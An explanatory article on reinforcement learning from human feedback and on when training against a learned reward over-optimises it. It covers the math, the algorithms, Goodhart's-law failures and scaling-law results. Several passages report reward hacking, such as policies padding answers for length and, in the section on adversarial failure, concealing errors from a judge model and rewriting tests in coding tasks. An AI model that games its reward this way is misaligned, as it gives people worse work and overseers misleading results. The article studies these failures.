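# When to move from reward modelling to reinforcement learning against a learned reward

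## What happens between a preference dataset and a trained model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. After pretraining, a model continues text in the manner of the documents it learned from, which is not the same as answering a question well. To improve its answers, developers first train the model to imitate good ones. They then ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model on those comparisons to score answers, and adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), presents this sequence as the standard framework for aligning language models with human preferences.

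The final stage, training against the reward model's score, is optional. A team with a set of comparisons and a reward model can instead use the score to pick among answers, train directly on the comparisons, or collect more comparisons from people. The best choice depends largely on how far the score can rise before it stops tracking what people want.

### From demonstrations to a reward model

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. The team gathers prompts with good responses, usually from human experts, and trains the model to give each token (a word or a fragment of one) in those responses higher probability. The resulting model becomes the reference policy, the baseline for measuring drift in later stages. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a response.

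Good demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is no single correct response. Liu and colleagues point out that comparing responses is often easier than writing them, so in the second stage labelers only choose which of two responses they prefer. Each record in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two responses and a label showing which one was preferred.

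The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs one number in place of next-token probabilities. The standard link between that number and the labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

The score of response y to prompt x is r(x, y). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares these scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of who will win. If one response scores 1.2 and the other 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and the formula gives a 0.69 chance that the labeler chooses the first.

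Training minimises the average negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labelers' choices. In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the labeler picked the first response and 1.17 if the labeler picked the second. Over many pairs, this pushes scores apart where labelers agree and keeps them close where labelers disagree.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would fit the label exactly as well as any other pair 0.8 apart. The data therefore can't determine an absolute level, and a score of 3 means nothing on its own. Teams pick a zero point by convention. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) shifted its scores so that the human-written summaries in its dataset averaged zero.

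### The objective and its exact solution

With a reward model in hand, the team could simply aim for the highest average score. In practice it subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The KL divergence is the average, over responses the policy produces, of the logarithm of the probability the policy assigns to the response divided by the probability the reference policy assigns to it. It is measured in nats, and it is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. Beta is the amount subtracted from the reward for each nat. Stiennon and colleagues say this penalty deters the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its responses similar to those the reward model saw in training.

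This objective has an exact solution, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write as

$$\pi^{*}(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The policy that maximises the objective gives each response its probability under the reference policy, multiplied by exp(reward/beta) and divided by a constant Z so that the probabilities sum to one. To prove this, Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook, flips the sign of the objective, divides by beta and rearranges the result into the KL divergence between the policy and this distribution, minus log Z. Z does not depend on the policy, so the optimum is where the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero, which happens only when the two distributions match.

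Suppose a prompt has just two possible responses. The reference policy gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0 and 2. With beta at 1, A keeps a weight of 0.9 and B's weight becomes 0.1 × e², or about 0.74. After rescaling, B has a probability of about 0.45. A smaller beta moves it much further:

| Beta | Probability of B | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
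|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 0.25 | 0.997 | 1.99 | 2.28 |

Because the reward scales the reference policy's probability for each response, a response that the policy almost never gives needs a large reward to become likely. If the reference policy gives a response one time in a million and all the alternatives have a reward of zero, that response needs a reward of about 14 times beta to reach even odds. Lowering beta reduces the reward that such rare responses need, including those unlike anything the labelers saw.

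The normalising constant Z sums over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a real language model, and training only approaches the optimum. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) tested how close training gets, using a small model and a known reward for positive sentiment. After 2 million sampled continuations, the policy's reward was still well below the best available at the same KL divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap.

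### One step of reinforcement learning

The early large-scale systems used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In each step, the current policy samples responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each finished response, and the KL penalty is subtracted from the score. A separate value network, or critic, estimates at each token the final result the response was heading for. A token's advantage is roughly how much the actual result exceeded that estimate. The update then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with negative advantage. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, say 20%, from its value at sampling time, clipping stops the objective from rewarding further movement in that direction. The updated policy then samples the next batch.

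The clip limits only individual steps, so many small steps can still move the policy a long way over a whole run if beta is low.

The critic is a burden because it adds another large model. Stiennon and colleagues used a value network and a reward model that were each as large as the policy. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) removes the critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt, treats each whole response as one action, and calculates each response's advantage as its score minus the mean score of the others. For scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the last response has an advantage of 6 − 2 = 4. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) also drops the critic but keeps PPO's clip. It subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the standard deviation, so the same response has an advantage of about 1.6. This division matters when the reward model is noisy, because four responses whose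 scores differ by hundredths produce advantages as large as four whose scores differ by whole points.

*Back to Basics* (2024) argues that PPO is needlessly complicated for a pretrained model. In its experiments, plain REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm in this family, beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate on every pairing of dataset and base model. This supports choosing the simpler algorithms because they cost less to run. It has little bearing on whether to use reinforcement learning at all, because all of these algorithms optimize the same reward model's score and are affected by its mistakes.

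### The four choices

Once the reward model exists, the team can do one of four things next:

- Collect more comparisons and refit the reward model.
- Use best-of-n sampling: draw n responses from the reference policy and return the one with the highest score, with no training.
- Train directly on the pairs with a method such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the exact solution above to turn the Bradley–Terry loss into a loss on the policy itself.
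- Run reinforcement learning against the reward model.

The best-documented early figures on labor and compute come from Stiennon and colleagues. Their comparisons took thousands of labeler hours, and reinforcement learning on a model with 6.7 billion parameters took about 320 GPU-days. Doubling the data raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs by only about 1.1%. Best-of-n needs almost no compute up front, but every answer requires n generations and n scorings. DPO uses the least compute of the methods that change the weights, since it needs neither fresh samples nor a critic. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning has slightly outperformed DPO in several comparisons. The most common explanation is that DPO learns from responses that earlier or different models produced.

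Best-of-n is also the easiest method to reverse. It never changes the weights, so a team that finds a flaw in the reward model can replace it and carry on. DPO and reinforcement learning both train the preferences into the weights. The team can return to the old checkpoint, but it loses the compute it used and any later training that built on the new model. The preference labels stay useful longer than a model trained by either method. Both Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues retrained their reward models on all the labels they had collected so far.

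The options differ most in how far they can move the policy. Best-of-n can multiply a response's probability by n at most, because it can return only what the reference policy draws. In the example with A and B, best-of-4 returns B 34% of the time and best-of-16 returns it 81% of the time, but best-of-16 would return a one-in-a-million response less than 16 times in a million. Reinforcement learning has no such limit if beta is low enough. DPO targets the same optimum using a fixed set of pairs, so it gets no direct signal about responses outside them.

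More preference data changes how far the team can usefully move the policy, but does not itself move it. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive that the useful KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, for a stylised model in which response quality follows a bell curve. Ten times the labels would then add about 2.3 nats. That is a modest gain for a large labelling cost, though it may still be the best return available to a team with few labels.

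### Where the method came from

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, asked people to compare one- to two-second clips of agents playing Atari games or controlling simulated robots. About 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, were enough to train a simulated robot to do backflips. But when the researchers fitted the reward predictor only to comparisons from the start of training, the agent could behave bizarrely. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally indefinitely.

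Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI extended the method to pretrained language models. It worked with little data for style. After 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original's in 86% to 88% of cases. For summarisation, a model trained with 60,000 labels mostly copied whole sentences from the source text (71% of its sentences for Reddit posts, 98% for news articles), yet labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% and 84% of the time, respectively. The researchers suspected that labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the reward model fitted its labels well, but the labels measured copying instead of summary quality.

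Stiennon and colleagues changed how OpenAI collected the data by gathering comparisons in large batches and giving labelers regular feedback. Labelers preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. This result made the recipe look ready for general use, and OpenAI's InstructGPT followed in 2022.

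### Why accuracy on labels is not enough

In the summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues also tested the effects of over-optimisation. They trained a range of policies against one reward model with different KL penalties and had labelers compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labelers rated them lower than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with the labelers' judgments. This reward model was an earlier version. The project's best was nearly as accurate as a single human, and the experiment does not show how soon it would have failed.

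The proxy reward is the score that training optimises, and the gold reward is the measure an experiment treats as true quality. Human judgments are the natural gold standard, but they are slow and costly to collect throughout a training run, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a fixed reward model instead. This gold model labels the preference pairs, a proxy learns from those labels, and the gold model then scores the policy as it drifts during training. Aouad and colleagues repeat the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The design yields clean curves, but it leaves out the human labellers' own blind spots, such as a preference for copied sentences.

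The usual check before optimisation is ranking accuracy, the share of pairs that a reward model puts in the right order. The formulas above show that this check misses two things. The first is scale, because accuracy depends only on which score is higher, while the optimal policy depends on the size of the gap. Doubling every score leaves accuracy unchanged but shifts the optimum as if beta had halved, raising B from 0.45 to 0.86.

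Accuracy is also an average over the pairs in the dataset, whereas optimisation moves probability towards whatever scores highest. Suppose B's score of 2 is a mistake and its gold reward is −1, while A's is 0. One such prompt among hundreds barely lowers accuracy, and under the reference policy the average gold reward on that prompt is only −0.1. With beta at 0.25, the optimised policy gives B almost every time, so the proxy reward is close to its maximum of 2 and the gold reward is close to −1.

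The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model that Stiennon and colleagues trained was worse at recognizing improvements that made a summary shorter. When labelers made small improvements to a summary, the model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for human evaluators. When the improvement also shortened the summary, the model's rate fell to 62.6%, compared with 76.4% for humans. The policies did learn to write longer summaries, and length explained about a third of the largest policy's lead over its supervised counterpart. Some of the extra length was probably useful, since longer summaries cover more of the post, but the headline accuracy figure doesn't show how much.

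## Why can true quality fall while the learned reward rises?

A reward model that favours long summaries is one case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote the original version in 1975, about monetary policy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, split it into four kinds of failure:

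- Regressional: choosing high scores also chooses lucky noise in the scores.
- Extremal: optimisation moves into a region where the old link between score and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: the optimiser acts on something that goes along with quality but doesn't produce it.
- Adversarial: an agent with other aims works on the measure itself.

The four often occur together, but some only make the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward, while others make it fall. Stopping training early helps only if the gold reward would otherwise fall.

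### Noise slows the gains

Suppose the reward model's score is true quality X plus independent noise Z, and both follow bell curves. A response with a high score is then probably good and probably lucky as well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the expected split:

$$\text{true gain} = \text{proxy gain} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

Both gains are measured from the average under the reference policy. If true quality and the noise each have a variance of 1, the fraction is one half, so a proxy gain of 2 brings a true gain of 1. If the noise variance is 0.25 instead, the fraction is 0.8, and the same proxy gain brings a true gain of 1.6.

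The fraction is positive and stays the same however high the score goes, so every extra point of proxy reward adds the same amount of true quality. With a noise variance of 1, the proxy gain exceeds the true gain by 1 point when the proxy gain is 2 and by 2 points when it is 4, but further training still improves true quality. If this were the only problem, stopping early would just give up some of that improvement. The gold reward in the *Scaling Laws* experiments did fall, so either the noise there didn't meet these assumptions or something else caused the fall.

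*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that regressional failure is the easiest kind to overcome, since Bayesian reasoning corrects for it. If every score is equally noisy, the correction shrinks them all by the same fraction, which makes the forecast of quality more accurate but doesn't change the ranking. When the noise varies, the correction can change the ranking. A response that scores 2 with a noise variance of 1 has an expected quality of 1, while one that scores 1.5 with a noise variance of 0.25 has an expected quality of 1.2, so it is the better choice. But this requires an estimate of the noise on each response, and a standard reward model outputs only the score.

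Noise can depend on quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses the case where quality X and error Z are jointly normal with covariance c. The fraction becomes (Var(X) + c) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2c). It can be negative if the errors vary more than quality does and tend to favour bad responses. With variances of 1 and 4 and a covariance of −1.5, each extra point of proxy reward lowers quality by a quarter of a point. That loss begins with the first step of training, so an early quality check should catch it. The relationship between proxy reward and quality is linear in this case, and a gold reward that rises first and falls later requires a nonlinear one.

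Majka and El-Mhamdi also show that the correlation between score and quality among responses scoring above a threshold drops towards zero as the threshold rises. This happens even when average quality keeps improving, which is why they call the case benign. A weak correlation among the highest-scoring responses therefore isn't enough reason on its own for a team to stop.

### Leaving the range of the data

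*Scaling Laws* illustrates extremal failure with answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model can learn that longer is better at any length. As an invented example, suppose true quality is L − L²/8, where L is the length in hundreds of words, so quality peaks at 400 words. If labelers compare only answers of 50 to 150 words, the line 0.125 + 0.75L fits true quality almost perfectly over that range.

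| Length in words | True quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 150 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 400 | 2.00 | 3.13 |
| 800 | 0.00 | 6.13 |

This reward model ranks every pair in its data correctly. Optimising against it improves quality up to 400 words, well beyond the range that labelers saw. Past that length, the score keeps climbing at the same rate while quality falls to zero.

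According to *Scaling Laws*, extremal failure probably caused most of the decline in the paper's experiments, though they did not isolate its effect. The paper reports that optimised policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that strong optimisation pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model's data barely covered, where superficial features dominate the score.

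Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. In the length example, the reward model is too simple, and a more flexible model trained on a wider range of lengths would fix it. In other cases, the reward model is right about everything in its data, but the relationship changes outside the range of that data. Their example is wind speed, whose relationship with height changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, so readings taken below the layer are misleading about speeds above it, no matter how many there are. Similarly, more comparisons between a reference policy's ordinary answers may be little help in judging text unlike any of them.

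Stopping early protects against extremal failure because it keeps the policy close to the responses that labelers compared, but it is harder to know when to stop. *Embedded Agency* points out that behaviour can change sharply outside the familiar range, so a smooth curve so far is weak evidence about what further training will do.

### Correlates and exploits

Length can also predict quality in the data without causing it. Informative answers tend to be long, even if adding words never makes an answer more informative. A policy that pads its answers then earns more reward without improving them. *Scaling Laws* argues that this would look much like noise, with quality improving more slowly than the score suggests. Quality would fall if the padding itself annoys readers.

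A team can tell the two length problems apart by padding some answers without adding information and asking labelers to compare them with the originals. If the reward model scores the padded versions higher but labelers don't prefer them, it is rewarding length, which only correlates with quality. Wang and colleagues list politeness, formatting and agreement with the user as other features that are easier to produce than a better answer. Stopping early limits how much the policy learns to rely on such features, but the reward model's error remains for the next run.

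The standard example of adversarial failure comes from colonial India, where the British authorities supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras and some people began breeding them. *Scaling Laws* judged its 2022 models too weak for this kind of failure and warned that its curves might break down for stronger ones. By 2026, Wang and colleagues had listed concealing errors from a judge model and rewriting the tests in coding tasks among the typical patterns of reward hacking. The word "adversarial" fits these cases only loosely, because a policy can find an exploit through trial and error without any plan to deceive, and training will reinforce the exploit whether or not there was a plan.

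Early stopping is least reliable when true quality collapses suddenly. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which the true reward rose along with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed. If a policy finds an exploit between two checkpoints, the quality curve up to the first checkpoint may give no warning.

### When a small KL divergence is no protection

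The KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that it can fail if the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an extreme score shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, that chance shrinks much faster.

Suppose the chance that a response from the reference policy scores above t is 1/t³, so one response in a million scores above 100. A policy that gives such responses 1.3% of the time, but otherwise matches the reference policy, has an average reward about 2 points higher and a KL divergence of only 0.11 nats. With a threshold of 10,000, the same gain requires those responses just 0.013% of the time, and the KL divergence drops to 0.0024 nats. Raising the threshold further can keep the 2-point gain while the divergence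 shrinks towards zero.

If a quantity is normally distributed, a KL divergence of d nats can move its average by at most √(2d) standard deviations, which is about 0.07 at 0.0024 nats. So if true quality is normally distributed and the reward model's errors have the heavy tail, almost none of the 2-point gain can come from better true quality.

Kwa and colleagues prove this result under few assumptions: the reward must be heavy-tailed under the reference policy, have a finite average, and depend only on the finished response, as it does in ordinary RLHF. Errors don't have to be independent of quality. However, the proof only shows that such policies exist. Training may never reach them, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both keep growing. They are more worried about setups that hold the KL divergence at a target, where making a few hacks more extreme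 can raise the average reward more than keeping the other answers good.

They also tested whether the scores of real reward models have heavy tails. They scored random token sequences with two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one (Starling) with 7 billion, and had Starling score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly like bell curves, but it was unclear whether Starling's scores on random text had heavy tails. A search for high-scoring sequences found nothing worth exploiting: a policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward, with a KL divergence of about 13 nats. This is moderately reassuring about those two models, but it is weaker evidence about larger models or about exploits that such a search would miss among more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

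Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound, relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit. That doesn't fit the declines that *Scaling Laws* measured. Kwa and colleagues favor the explanation that real errors depend on quality, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors.

Dependence can do the damage even when the errors look harmless. In one of their examples, true quality is a bell curve with a variance of 1. The reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad responses, and its errors on middling ones average zero but have a variance of 4. Responses that score above 1 have an average quality of about 0.74. For responses that score above 3, the average is only about 0.34, because most of them are middling responses with lucky errors. (Kwa and colleagues say the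 average goes to zero at extreme thresholds. By direct calculation it creeps back towards 1, but it still doesn't grow without limit.)

Quality can also drop below where it started. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where over-optimising is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure determines which form occurs. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form in which the worst responses tend to get the largest errors. In one version, each doubling of an already high score threshold cuts average quality to about a quarter of its previous value. With a slightly lighter tail, each doubling cuts it to about an eighth, so a lighter tail isn't always safer when errors depend on quality.

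If true quality is light-tailed, stopping a run early, at a low KL divergence, limits how far average quality can move. Under the bell-curve limit, a run that ends at 0.02 nats can't have moved average quality by more than 0.2 standard deviations, up or down. At 8 nats the limit is 4 standard deviations, which is too loose to be useful in practice. Since a rare exploit can supply most of the average reward, a team should read the highest-scoring responses as well as track the averages.

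### Almost any reward model can be hacked

Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy reward is safe to optimise no matter how training proceeds. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Very few proxies are unhackable, and even a proxy that ranks every response correctly can be hackable.

The gold reward can fall while the proxy reward rises, even when the reward model ranks every response correctly. Suppose three responses have gold rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the reward model scores them 0, 1.5 and 2. A policy that gives the best response 60% of the time and the worst 40% of the time averages 1.2 on both measures. If it switches to always giving the middle response, its proxy reward rises to 1.5 and its gold reward falls to 1.

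The general theorem covers any set of policies where the probabilities can be adjusted slightly in every direction. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant or ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does. For a single prompt, a proxy with the same ranking must equal the gold reward multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. Restricting the set to policies that already do well doesn't help, because small adjustments are still possible among them. With a finite set of policies, such as ten saved checkpoints, some imperfect proxy is always both unhackable and informative, but the theorem gives a team no reason to think its own reward model is one.

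Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and recommend checking the trained policy before deployment. They also concede that their definition may be too strict, and that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". A reward counts as hackable if some change to the policy would raise it while lowering true quality, even if training never makes that change. So the theorem rules out a guarantee that more reward is always better, but it is very weak evidence that a particular short run will go wrong.

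*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a more practical threshold. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the starting policy, and hacking occurs when the optimised policy has a lower true reward than the starting policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the same definition. A run that gains 1.5 points of gold reward and then loses 1 has over-optimised, but it hasn't hacked the reward by this definition. The definition seems right for judging whether training was worth doing, but it is too lenient for deciding when to stop.

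### How a good direction turns bad

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall with geometry. It represents each policy as a point, with coordinates that give how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The points for all possible policies form a solid shape with flat sides, and average reward is a linear function of the coordinates. For one prompt with three possible responses, the coordinates are the three response probabilities and the shape is a triangle.

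Suppose responses A, B and C have proxy rewards of 0, 2 and 3, and gold rewards of 0, 3 and 1. The policy starts with equal probability on each response and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest.

| Stage | A | B | C | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| A runs out | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2.60 | 1.80 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

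At first the policy moves probability away from A, which both rewards rank last. Once A has none left, the policy is on an edge of the triangle and can raise the proxy only by moving probability from B to C, which lowers the gold reward. The KL-regularised optimum from the previous section follows a smoother version of this path. As beta decreases, its gold reward rises to about 1.54, near a beta of 1.7, and then falls towards 1, even though the example involves no noise or heavy tail.

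In this example, the angle between the two rewards, measured within the triangle, is 60 degrees. Whenever the angle is below 90 degrees, the gold reward is guaranteed to improve until the policy reaches an edge. The policy changes direction at each edge and may then start to lower the gold reward, which is less likely when the angle is smaller. Karwowski and colleagues found that the gold reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments with small artificial environments. They generated the rewards at random, so the figure shows that the pattern is common but doesn't estimate how likely it is for a language model.

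The geometry also gives a stopping rule for a team that has an upper bound on the angle: stop when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below its initial rate times the sine of that bound. In the example, the rate along the edge is 0.33 of the initial rate. The sine of 60 degrees is 0.87, so a bound of 60 degrees stops the run where A runs out, at the best gold reward on the path. If the team had wrongly set the bound at 15 degrees, whose sine is 0.26, the run would have continued to C.

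The rule prevented a fall in every experiment. It also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it guards against a fall in every possible true reward within the angle, and most of those would have kept rising. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. For a language model, calculating the distances exactly is infeasible and the angle is unknown, though they suggest estimating the angle from a sample of expensive expert judgements.

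## How far can a reward model be optimised before quality stops improving?

The geometry explains why the gold reward can rise and then fall, but a team can't use it to work out where the peak lies for its own reward model. Finding the peak requires measurements at many stages of optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, provided the first detailed set, and later researchers still compare their results with its curves.

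The gold reward came from a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred, and held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty, so the policy kept drifting from its starting point throughout training.

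### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measure optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two short formulas fit the gain in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Alpha and beta are constants fitted to the runs separately for each method. (This beta is not the weight on the KL penalty.) Roughly, alpha sets how fast quality improves at first, and beta sets how strongly that improvement falls off with further optimisation.

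Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where its height is βd.

In an invented example, β is 0.2 for both methods, and α is 1 for best-of-n and 0.6 for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n then peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, and reinforcement learning peaks at d = e² ≈ 7.4, or about 55 nats.

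| KL divergence (nats) | Gold gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 6.25 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 10 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 1.39 |
| 55 | – | 1.48 (peak) |
| 100 | – | 1.39 |

The KL divergence of best-of-n is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, and the paper uses this upper bound as its value. In this example, best-of-n takes about 1,400 samples to reach the peak and about 200 billion to lose the whole gain, so no team would ever see it lose the whole gain, whereas reinforcement learning can do so just by running longer.

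The reinforcement learning formula also shows how much gain is lost when a run stops too early or too late. A run that ends at x times the peak distance keeps a fraction x(1 − log x) of the maximum gain, whatever alpha and beta are. It keeps 95% of the gain if it ends at half the peak's KL divergence, 92% at double, 85% at a quarter and 61% at four times. A team that is unsure where the peak lies therefore loses less by stopping too early than too late, and it also saves compute.

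Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats). They then ran up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats), and the formula predicted the new results well. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve to the early part of each run and compared it with the rest. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

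"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which is the score a team sees during training. The coefficients in its formula for the gold reward, alpha and beta, can only be estimated from gold scores, so a team without a trusted outside measure of quality can't work out where quality will peak.

A KL limit found with one optimisation method doesn't apply to another. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and that its gold reward started falling at a much higher KL divergence. KL divergence measures every change in the policy's probabilities, including changes that affect neither reward. When the researchers compared the two methods at the same proxy reward, the curves looked much more alike, although PPO reached a somewhat higher peak.

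### Larger reward models and more data

Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single alpha fitted every size of proxy, while beta fell smoothly as the proxy grew. A small fall in beta has a large effect because the peak depends on the exponential of alpha/beta. In the example above, lowering beta from 0.20 to 0.18 raises the best gain from 1.48 to 1.86 and moves the peak from 55 nats to 106. The peak's location is therefore hard to forecast, since a 10% error in beta can nearly double the predicted KL divergence.

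Newer experiments also suggest that larger reward models can produce better policies. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained models to write creative fiction, using reward models that picked the better of two stories. At each step, the policy wrote new pairs of stories and was trained on the reward model's choices with an online form of DPO. A gold judge with 32 billion parameters then compared the stories, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the best rating was 1488 for a reward model of the same size, 1549 for one with 8 billion parameters and 1719 for one with 14 billion. Enlarging a reward model can therefore help even when it is already larger than the policy. The pattern was less regular for reward models that reasoned before choosing, where the 8-billion-parameter model led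 to a higher rating (1507) than the 14-billion one (1451).

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size in *Scaling Laws* did little better than chance. Larger proxies improved faster beyond that point, but they didn't need noticeably less data to reach it. Gao and colleagues say this contradicts other findings at OpenAI and may be specific to their setup.

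Training longer on the same comparisons didn't make up for having too few. A reward model at chance has a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered the average loss to 0.686, and four passes lowered it to 0.684 with no change in gold reward. One pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655 and substantially improved the gold reward. A team whose reward model is barely above chance should collect more comparisons before trying any form of optimisation.

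### Policy size and the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one exploited the reward model's mistakes hardly any sooner. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

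*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports similar evidence from larger models, with policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on medical questions. During training, a weak model checked each answer against a list of criteria. A separate reference panel gave the larger policies higher scores, but the share of the weak model's newly credited criteria that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate at all three sizes.

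In the fiction experiments with reward models that reasoned first, Raychev and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold rating peaked near step 130 and the 4-billion one's near step 320, while smaller policies were still close to their best when training ended at about step 460. This doesn't directly contradict Gao and colleagues, who compared peaks by KL divergence rather than training step, since a larger policy may move further in each step. But a team can't assume that the number of steps that suited a small trial policy will suit a larger one.

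A KL limit may not transfer between policies either. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, with a bonus for keeping responses varied. At similar KL divergences, the 2.8-billion-parameter model had over-optimised severely, while the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models had not collapsed. The largest model trained stably at one learning rate but over-optimised at a rate ten times higher.

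Gao and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty and found that gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without a penalty. The penalty therefore had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. It did raise the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, so the proxy overstated quality by more. The researchers warn that this result may be especially sensitive to training settings, and they tested only one pairing of policy and reward model. On this evidence, a penalty is a reasonable way to stop the policy at a chosen distance, but it doesn't improve gold reward at that distance.

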